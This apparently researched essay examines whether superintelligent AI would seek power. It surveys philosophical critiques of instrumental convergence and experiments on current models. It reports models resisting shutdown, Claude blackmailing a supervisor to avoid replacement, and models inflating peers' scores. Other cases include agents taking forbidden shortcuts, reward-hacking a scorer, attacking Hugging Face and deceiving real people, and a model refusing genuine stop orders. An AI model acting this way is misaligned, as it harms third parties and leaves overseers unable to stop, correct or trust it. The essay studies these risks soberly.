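Bostrom says that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence. Gallow rejects the inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars might help him pursue his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind first, because that would only delay the delivery.

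Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources at so little cost that doing so would always be worthwhile. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. In his view, this risks projecting human desires onto an alien intelligence. It's a clever reversal, because people who worry about superintelligence usually warn others against this projection.

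Sometimes, though, the goal itself shows whether gathering resources is worth the time. Suppose an agent wants to finish a 1,000-hour calculation as soon as possible. It can spend an hour getting a computer that is ten times as fast, which would cut the total to 101 hours. Unless it objects to getting the computer, it should do so, whatever its other preferences. If it only wanted the milk, that hour would be wasted. The larger the goal, the safer it is to predict that an agent will gather resources first.

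Gallow then works out what an agent with random desires, which he calls Sia, would choose. He proves that in a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with the three-in-four result because the two calculations are about different situations. Suppose an agent that continues will end up in one of the three other states by chance. It then has to compare the value of shutting down with the average value of those states. If high and low values are equally likely, this average is as likely to be below the value of shutting down as above it, so continuing is best in only half of all cases. In the small case, continuing is best more often because the agent can choose again after it continues.

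Gallow agrees that Sia would be biased towards acts that give her more choices later. He also finds biases towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that leave less to chance, but none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such.

The bias against chance arises even if Sia doesn't dislike risk. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by √(p₁² + p₂² + …), where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of its possible results. An act with a certain result scores 1, and an act with four equally likely results scores 0.5. If we don't know how much Sia likes any of the results, the four-way gamble will probably seem middling to her, because the good and bad results tend to cancel out. The certain act is more likely to seem either excellent or terrible. When she has three or more options, it is therefore more likely to be her favourite, and also more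 likely to be the one she likes least. In one of Gallow's examples, the probabilities that she chooses each of three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

These differences are small and don't always favour survival. Gallow points out that if Sia is a very disruptive agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

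Sharadin has a different objection to the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. He says nobody has explained what "promote" means here. If it means making success more likely, we need to say what the act is being compared with. Suppose a man will get a job only if he does nothing further about his application. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin concludes that, on this reading, an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. He also considers the view that an act promotes a goal by fitting it, and argues that neither view supports Bostrom's conclusion.

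For an agent that wants 1,000 paper clips, seizing the world's steel may work better than doing nothing, but it probably won't work better than buying a box of wire. This is a good reason to distrust the popular version of the argument, which New Humanist, for example, describes as the idea that a superintelligence "will seek more resources and remove obstacles" whatever its goal. Sharadin's objection is weaker against the formal results, because Turner and Tarsney already compare one option with another. Sharadin also suspects that any reasons a superintelligence had to seize resources would be very weak. This is a more serious challenge to the formal results, because an agent with a weak reason to seize resources can have a much stronger reason not to.

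### Whether a goal would last

The method assumes that an agent keeps its goal long enough for people to base predictions on it. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon question this in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They argue that the case for alarm is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that people can't control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on whether its goals are worth pursuing. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal.

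Müller and Cannon are right that a forecaster can't assume a goal will survive reflection. But an agent that reflects on its goals has to judge them by some standard, and that standard could be its present goals. A superintelligent paper clip maker could ask whether paper clips are worth making and conclude that they are, because making them increases the number of paper clips. Its openness to reflection is reassuring only if we believe that reflection leads any intelligent mind towards morality. Some philosophers believe this and others, following Hume, do not. An AI might also be dangerous without general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense, if it were much better than people at strategy, hacking and persuasion.

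*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) challenges the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. If a man trains for a marathon and then loses interest in it, he trains while he has the goal and has no reason to train afterwards. At no point does he fail to take the means to a goal he has. Giving up a goal is therefore not a failure of instrumental rationality, and we can't conclude that an agent will protect its goals just because it is instrumentally rational.

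In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one reader replied that the dispute is about the word "goal". The reader fears systems that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Someone like that would refuse a drug that made him willing to kill, because he cares whether people die, not just about acting on whatever goals he happens to have. The runner, by contrast, may not mind losing interest in marathons. We can't tell from instrumental rationality alone which of them a superintelligence would resemble.

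Most of the formal models assume that an agent judges future events by its present goals, so it will usually try to keep those goals. Gallow finds a bias towards only one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's desires, and Southan, Ward and Semler reject that item. The disagreement matters to engineers because an agent that protects its goals would also resist having them corrected.

### How much power, and at whose expense

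Even if an agent seeks power, it may not seek enough to endanger anybody. The argument for existential risk needs agents that would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad thinks that people who worry about superintelligence often slide to this claim from the much weaker one that agents would seek power. He finds money useful and hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people try to take over the world, and he thinks most wouldn't want to.

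The theorem doesn't establish this. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower others. Thorstad adds that resistance to shutdown matters most if an agent is already doing harm. An agent could resist shutdown only to keep counting grains of sand, without trying to rule anyone.

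Thorstad describes two ways in which an agent's values could be bad enough for the argument to work. It might care far too little about disempowering people. Or it might care a good deal, but be able to produce so much of something else it values that this outweighs its concern for people. Thorstad calls this second case "rapid swamping". Suppose an agent values a paper clip at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at −1,000,000. It will leave people alone while taking over would gain it only a few thousand extra clips, but will take over once it could gain a billion, even though its values haven't changed. Bostrom warned about this in his 2012 paper, where an agent that calculates the digits of pi cooperates with people until it expects to get more digits by destroying them.

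Thorstad doubts that AI systems trained on vast amounts of human writing would have such badly skewed values. He accepts that training sometimes goes wrong. In one experiment, an agent that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he notes that many such examples come from very simple systems. He also asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would act out one of Russell's scenarios, in which a superintelligence gives everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the objection, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent would do if given the task and the means to carry it out.

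Tarsney defends a modest form of instrumental convergence, partly in reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He says that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If an agent gains new lotteries and loses none, and we know nothing about its goals, it is more likely than not to prefer its new position. For example, an agent that stays in operation can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were off, so it keeps that option and gains others.

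Most real choices add some options and remove others, so it may be impossible to tell which position gives an agent more power. Tarsney proves this with an example that can be shown with four outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The other path lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally will take the first path, because it can rule out the one it dislikes. An agent that likes only one outcome will take the second path, because it then has a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. A forecaster who doesn't know how many of the outcomes an agent likes can't say which path it is likely to take.

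Pursuing power can also be risky. Suppose the agent in the small case can continue only by resisting people who want to switch it off. It fails with probability p, and failure leads to the worst possible outcome, which has a value of 0. If the values it assigns to the other outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, resisting is best in 3/4 × (1 − p) of cases. With a one-in-three chance of failing, it will therefore resist in only half of cases. But if it could choose among 1,000 end states after succeeding, it would resist in about two-thirds of cases at the same risk, because it could almost certainly find a state it valued very highly.

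This fits Tarsney's conclusion that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let them bring about almost any outcome. He thinks it may be of little use for predicting agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't hope for such power and seeking power means taking risks and giving up other things. Predicting what a superintelligence would do therefore depends partly on how many rivals it would have.

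Having power doesn't always mean taking it from somebody else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so meek that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order, in his sense. They would come into conflict if they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way. A superintelligence that needed the land, energy or computers that people use would come into conflict with them in the same way, so the risk to people depends on what its goals require and whether it cares about the people in its way.

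All these predictions are about agents that have lasting goals and choose whatever they expect to serve those goals best. If a very capable system is like this, and training hasn't given it a stronger reason to do otherwise, we can expect it to keep its options open when it gives up little by doing so. But a system can be very capable without being like this. Some theorists argue that any sufficiently optimised agent will come to behave as if it were maximising a single measure of value, because agents that don't can be tricked into guaranteed losses. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument, but he expects companies to build increasingly goal-directed systems, because a machine that can carry out a complex plan without supervision can replace human labour.

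## What experiments and incidents with current AI systems add

Since 2025, researchers have put real language models in much the same position as Russell's imaginary coffee robot. They give a model a task and some way to prevent its own shutdown or break a rule that slows it down, then count how often it does so. These experiments test goal-based reasoning on existing systems, but their implications for a superintelligence, which nobody can test, are much less clear.

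### Models that dodged a shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known experiment on whether AI models resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) treats it as the most comprehensive of its kind. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, each model learned that using the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

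The researchers also tried telling the models to comply with shutdown requests. GPT-5 then stopped resisting and o3 resisted only 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over all others. Thorstad points out that the resistance that remained after the first instruction therefore came largely from one of the thirteen models.

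Accepting shutdown meant leaving the maths unfinished, so the models may have resisted only because it was unclear which instruction mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, tested this explanation with colleagues at Google DeepMind. In their version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown immediately in only 7 per cent of 1,000 trials, though it counted as non-compliant if it first tried to save its work. When the team added a warning that it must allow a shutdown, it complied 84 per cent of the time. When they also specified that shutdown came before the maths and explained how to comply, it complied every time, even when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

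Google DeepMind makes Gemini, so it had an interest in a reassuring result, but the same instructions also worked on two of OpenAI's models. The team then ran a control experiment in which the order to shut down came after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

A model that valued its own survival should have resisted being wiped as strongly after the maths as before it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a strong survival drive in these models. But goal-based reasoning does not assume such a drive. The coffee robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, so the theory predicts the result of the control experiment too.

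Some readers of the DeepMind post made a similar objection. One argued that the models had still reasoned from a goal to the usefulness of staying on, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. One of the investigators replied that a model may avoid shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, or because the model learned in training to preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the experiment showed only the first, which he found much less worrying, because people who can type in a model's goals can also type in limits. The reader didn't think this distinction mattered much, because a model that worked out afresh in every session that staying on was useful would be about as dangerous as one that had learned to preserve itself in training.

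They also disagreed about how ambiguous the original instructions were. A reader compared the experiment to a maths quiz where you have agreed to hand over your pen if asked, so hiding it would be odd. A member of the team replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who is told that taking the key will end the game may assume that getting round this is the puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning supports the escape room comparison. In the version with an advance warning, the reasoning in 89 per cent of the non-compliant trials included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

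### Blackmail, fiction and chimpanzees

Conflicting instructions don't explain every result. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A reader of the DeepMind post pointed out that most models Anthropic tested still used blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the emails said their replacement would have the same priorities.

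This is a problem for the critics who blame ambiguity, but also for goal-based reasoning. An agent that cares only about achieving its goals should be willing to be replaced by a more capable successor with the same goals. Some of the models didn't believe the emails, which would give them a reason to resist. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, with little explanation. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

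Another possibility is that the models were imitating fiction. An executive with a secret, an incriminating inbox and a deadline could all come from a thriller, and anyone asked to continue the story might add a blackmail threat. In his interview with Kaplan, Mounk mentions the related theory that AI systems learn from science fiction how AI systems are supposed to behave. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes findings that fit this explanation better than the coffee robot argument. Some models have protected other models from shutdown, for example by inflating the other models' scores, often without any explicit incentive. A model doesn't usually need another model to keep running to finish its own task, but machines are often loyal to each other in stories.

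Misbehaviour copied from fiction could still do harm, but people should expect it when a model's situation resembles a story. A model that reasons from its goal will misbehave when doing so helps it reach that goal, even if the situation is mundane.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They say the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, for example, reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and concluded that Nim had largely been copying his teachers' signs. Like a film of one chimpanzee signing, an account of one model blackmailing an executive shows only that the behaviour can happen. To learn why it happens,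 researchers have to change one condition at a time and count how often the behaviour occurs.

### Breaking the rules at dull jobs

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with ten models and seven office tasks. In one task, a model has to stop a cloud service from slowing down because its budget has run short. It can scale the service back and ask for an extension, or it can take a shortcut and use another team's credits without the approval it needs. In other tasks, the shortcut is to tamper with the controls that will shut down the model's machine or to use an account that isn't assigned to it. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the model has to find it in the files.

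Each task came in eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, which gave 1,680 trials. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut, and the published differences imply that about 18 of the 86 cases came from those versions and so broke no rule.

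The comparisons between versions are more informative than the total. In the basic version, where the shortcut was forbidden but the proper route worked, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 trials. When the researchers blocked the proper route, the number rose to 37. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, and also telling them that the stakes were existential made almost none. In the two versions that permitted the shortcut, models took it about 17 times when it helped with the task and about once when it didn't.

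This is some of the best evidence that current models break rules because doing so is useful, as goal-based reasoning predicts. If they had mainly been acting out a dramatic story, the dramatic wording should have had more effect. But the theory makes the broader claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same things, and these models were only trying to finish the tasks they had been given. Most had tried the proper route first, and the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user.

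In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for more general power-seeking. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them 2,800 ordinary maintenance jobs in all. An AI judge checked whether a model took more access or resources than it needed, hid what it was doing or resisted being stopped. In some runs, the researchers warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. In others, they said they would review its work for shortcuts. Some runs had both warnings and some had neither.

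The judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 jobs, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of these, or 1.4 per cent of all jobs. The corrected rates for individual models ran from zero to about 5 per cent. The threat of termination didn't raise the rate, which was 1 per cent with the threat alone and 2 per cent with no warning at all. As a check, the team told one model outright to seek power, and the judge flagged it in all 40 runs. The judge can therefore detect blatant power-seeking, though it might miss subtler kinds.

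Two findings show how hard it is to classify such behaviour. When threatened with termination, Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to fix jobs it had failed earlier, and said openly that it was doing so to stay above 70 per cent. This is self-preservation, though most employers would welcome it. The same model rejected 60 to 70 per cent of genuine security alerts with orders to stop work, reasoning that they had arrived through the wrong channel and were probably a trick. It may have been cautious rather than rebellious, but an operator who needed it to stop would have had the same problem.

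A low rate of rule-breaking in tests like these doesn't guarantee a low rate in use. A model that breaks no rules in 168 trials could still have a true rate of up to about 2 per cent, which would mean 20,000 violations in a million jobs.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 earlier studies on how well each measured what it claimed to measure and on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. None scored high on the second criterion. The paper judged the evidence for self-preservation, and for loss of control as a whole, "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality and not an estimate of the odds. Three of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action on AI risk, so they had little reason to play down the danger.

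### Consistent errors and random ones

Predicting a machine's behavior from its goals assumes that it pursues them consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether AI systems do this when they go wrong. Suppose two delivery robots both fail to deliver parcels correctly. One always takes them to the same wrong house, and the other leaves them in a different garden each time. After watching the first robot for a week, you can predict where the next parcel will go and start asking what the robot is trying to do. Watching the second is much less useful, because it may not be pursuing any goal.

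To measure the difference, the researchers give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

Incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always says 110 has an average squared error of 100, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that says 90 half the time and 110 the other half is right on average. Its average squared error is also 100, but all of it is variance, so its incoherence is 1. If a model alternates between 100 and 120, bias and variance each contribute 100, so its incoherence is 0.5. The researchers used one version of this split for multiple-choice questions and another for pass-or-fail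 software tests.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that was random. Hard questions take longer, which could have explained this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The error in the longer answers was still much more random, although both were about equally accurate.

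Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the size of these models increased, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

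Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, instrumental convergence would be a poor guide to those failures. A system that becomes incoherent partway through a plan won't reliably gather resources or resist being shut down, though it could still do serious damage.

But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour becomes steadier. If a small model's error consists of 80 points of bias and 20 of variance, and a larger model's consists of 5 of bias and 10 of variance, incoherence rises from 20 to 67 per cent even though variance halves. Most of the consistent error has disappeared, which is good news, and the higher percentage doesn't mean that capable models are erratic.

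The researchers also acknowledge a limit that matters more for the debate about superintelligence. All their main tasks have a known right answer, and they believe training had aimed the models at roughly the right target. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Wiener's bottle factory is an example of such an error. The researchers also found that averaging several attempts reduces the scatter, though an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

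Commercial pressure may also reduce incoherence. One reader who criticised the DeepMind post argued that companies will select models that succeed at long tasks, which requires steadily pursuing intermediate goals.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. In the larger incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack, which lasted several days.

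OpenAI put about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments to work on a set of hacking problems, and a program called a scorer judged their answers. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) says that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They were apparently trying to find out how the scorer worked. A version of the report on LessWrong describes one agent that considered the activity malicious and refused to take part.

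The evidence about motives is incomplete. noze also reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so an agent's written record of what it did isn't always reliable. A reader on LessWrong complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms for the investigators' access.

Later that month, AI agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute also took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. They took 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 trials of hacking challenges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so they hadn't broken out of anything. The agents sent malicious files to real people and left behind accounts that later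 agents could use. The institute called one sequence of actions its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

The attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, did no real-world harm. According to the institute's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it's uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after genies who grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted.

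Jerry Kaplan thinks people have badly misread the Hugging Face incident. He told Mounk that the agents did not "break out" and that the test environment failed, seemingly through incompetence and negligence. OpenAI had also turned off the models' safety controls. He considers that reasonable in a test, but compares it to cutting a car's brake line to see whether the car crashes. The number of agents does not impress him either, because they were one program running many times in parallel. He accepts that AI products can do a lot of damage, as a toy can choke a child, but objects to any suggestion that they have goals of their own.

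Kaplan is right that 700 agents running the same program aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence, but copies that share a fault can also fail together, which makes the fault more dangerous. He blames a badly built test environment, which explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face but not why they put days of work into it. Unlike a car without brakes, which crashes wherever it happens to be heading, they worked towards a particular result. That makes them agents in the sense used here, whether or not they have goals of their own in Kaplan's sense.

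The incident also doesn't look like a hot mess. If each agent had erred at random, their efforts should have scattered, but they combined into a single project. The message board may have let the agents correct one another's mistakes, as averaging did for the models in Hägele and colleagues' experiment.

Much of this behavior was of a kind that had been predicted. Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that serve the purpose people put into them instead of the one people intended, and agents that attack their own scorer are a clear case. Researchers call this tendency reward hacking. Uuk and colleagues had found only two good studies of it and noted that nobody had confirmed that it arises under natural conditions. The UK agents' deception fits the same reasoning, since deceiving somebody can help with almost any task, as it helped GPT-4 with its captcha.

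Other features were harder to foresee. Most of the formal arguments about goals describe a single agent and give no reason to expect that hundreds of copies would organise themselves on a message board. Nobody could have deduced from the goal of scoring well on a test that the agents would attack this particular company. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, whose job is to watch for such things, calls the attack "an absolutely wild incident". The agents also showed little sign of the drive for survival or conquest that popular stories lead people to expect. According to the investigators, they were trying to understand a scoring program.

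### From weaker systems to stronger ones

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is one obstacle to predicting a superintelligence by scaling up the behaviour of current systems. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10 per cent of real jobs but only 1 per cent of the tests it recognises, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. Researchers will then measure a rate of 1.9 per cent, less than a fifth of the true one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear remarks about being tested in their 1,680 transcripts, and the models had taken the shortcut in one of those 11 trials. But they can't count the trials in which a model recognised the test and didn't mention it. A more capable model will probably be better at recognising tests.

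A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. Gemini seems to have resisted shutdown partly because it treated the scenario as a puzzle, so it might behave better in a real office. But a model that mistakes a real situation for a test may do real harm, and this may have happened in the UK trials.

A successor may also be trained differently. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested one model, OLMo-3, at several points during a stage of training that rewards answers a program can check. The model showed behaviour such as self-preservation or resource-seeking in 25 per cent of cases at the start, 46 per cent after about 200 steps, and 12 per cent by the end. A forecaster who had seen only the first two figures would have expected the rate to keep rising. If a model can change this much in one stage of training,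 its behaviour is weak evidence about a successor built by other methods. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants answered after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly.

Greater ability can also change what a model does, even if its goals stay the same. In the SysAdmin experiment, Grok 4 Fast rarely cheated on its tests, apparently because it gave up on hard jobs after four or five attempts and never read the test files. GPT-5.2 kept trying, and once deleted a test script after struggling with a job for 15 turns. Similarly, Tarsney's argument predicts power-seeking mainly in agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and no experiment has given a model that chance.

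Thorstad argues that people who use Schlatter's maths experiment as evidence of existential risk need to show that agents would also resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. The models in the experiment had no reason to think that finishing some maths would hurt anyone. An agent about to cause a catastrophe would have a strong reason to accept being shut down if it cared at all about people.

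Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers can't make tests of the most dangerous behaviour fully realistic, so the evidence for it may stay weak even if the danger is real. Low rates of dangerous behaviour in today's models are therefore only slightly reassuring. Suppose the probability of seeing such low rates is 90 per cent if future systems will be safe and 80 per cent if they won't. Someone who initially saw a 10 per cent chance that future systems will be unsafe should then lower it to about 9 per cent. Testing several generations of models in the same way would be more informative, because it would show whether the rates change as models become more capable.

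## Why a more capable agent's actions are harder to predict than their results

Nobody can test a superintelligence, so anyone who wants to foresee what one would do has to reason about a mind better than their own. Vernor Vinge ran into this problem as a science fiction writer. He wanted to write about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence, but when he tried such a story, the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. A novelist can easily tell readers that a character is a genius, but to show the character outwitting everybody with a brilliant plan, the novelist must first think of the plan.

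### Vinge's principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed Vinge's difficulty into an argument about machines, which Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. So engineers who build a program that plays better than they do cannot always predict its moves, though they can still be confident that it will win. This is Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure of a more capable agent's actions while being fairly sure of their result.

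A reader of the Arbital page objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue by doing its calculations on paper. This is true in principle, but if a program checks 100 million positions before a move and a person checks one a minute, predicting that move would take her 190 years without sleep. Someone with a second copy of the program could predict the move by running it. The claim that a more capable agent's actions are hard to predict is therefore about what people can foresee unaided and in time.

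The principle also applies only to domains too complicated for perfect play, according to Arbital. In noughts and crosses, for example, an adult who knows the game never has to lose, and a superintelligence could do no better. An agent's skill makes its actions hard to predict only when the observer can't work out the best action. When the observer can, greater skill can even make the agent easier to predict. A mathematician who multiplies 17 by 24 will get 408, but a seven-year-old's answer is hard to guess.

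### Forty moves and ten forks

Chess ratings make it possible to put rough numbers on this. The Elo system converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a player whose rating is d points higher than her opponent's:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If d is 800, the power of ten is 0.01 and the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

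Suppose a club player faces a champion with this advantage, and at each of her 40 moves he can narrow her options to four that look equally likely. Uncertainty has a unit, the bit, which is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. A choice among four equally likely moves is 2 bits, so he has 80 bits of uncertainty about her 40 moves. If we ignore draws, his uncertainty about who will win is far smaller:

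−0.99 × log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

Comparing 80 with 0.08 exaggerates the contrast, because uncertainty about the result of a game with two possible results can never exceed one bit. A fairer comparison is between opponents of different strengths. The club player has a full bit of uncertainty about the result against an equal, 0.44 bits against someone 400 points stronger, and 0.08 against the champion. His uncertainty about the moves doesn't fall in the same way, and may rise if the champion finds moves he hasn't considered.

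Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than some other grandmaster, for someone too weak at chess to tell their moves apart. That person would make the same guesses about either player's next move, but would still expect Kasparov to do better when the two play each other. If Kasparov's rating is 200 points higher, for example, his expected score is 0.76.

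A player who moves at random is also hard to predict, but for a different reason. Imagine a maze with ten forks, where only one of the 1,024 possible routes leads out. A visitor who has no idea which route is correct has 10 bits of uncertainty about the route a guide who knows the maze will take, and just as much about a tourist who tosses a coin at each fork. But he can be almost certain that the guide will get out, while the tourist has one chance in 1,024. If the guide turns away from where the exit seems to be, the visitor should conclude that the path bends back, whereas a tourist who does so is probably lost. *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises* quotes Yudkowsky's description of the unpredictability of intelligence as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes."

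In another LessWrong discussion, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a reader objected that coins aren't intelligent, yet they also combine unpredictable steps with a predictable result. Nobody can predict a single toss, but 100 tosses will produce between 40 and 60 heads about 96 per cent of the time. The forecast for 100 tosses follows from the odds on each toss, but the visitor can't forecast the guide's success that way, because multiplying the visitor's odds at the ten forks would give the guide one chance in 1,024 as well. The visitor expects the guide to succeed only because he believes the guide chooses each turn to reach the exit. With a map, the visitor could predict every turn and would no longer need to think about what the guide wants.

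### When the stronger player loses

The Elo formula assumes that one number captures a player's strength, so anyone who can beat a champion can also beat a beginner. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports an exception in Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's groups of stones by surrounding them. The researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human.

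Their program, the attacker, trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It could use KataGo's neural network to see which replies were likely, but it learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. The first successful attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against a KataGo that didn't look ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, then ended the game while ahead on points. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, this attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

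The researchers then trained another attacker, which found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won 95.7 per cent of its games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 36 games out of 50.

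The attacker is a bad Go player, and amateurs beat it. Someone who knew only this, and that KataGo beats professionals, would have confidently and wrongly predicted that KataGo would win. KataGo also misjudged its chances, typically putting them above 99 per cent for most of the game and often reversing this estimate only one move before it lost the ring.

KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by starting some of its training games from positions containing these rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was to train KataGo against a series of attackers over nine rounds. The other was to build a new Go program around a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. The table shows how often attackers won against each defence. The new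 attackers were trained specifically against the defended program.

| Defence | Earlier attackers | New attackers, with the defender examining 65,536 positions per move |
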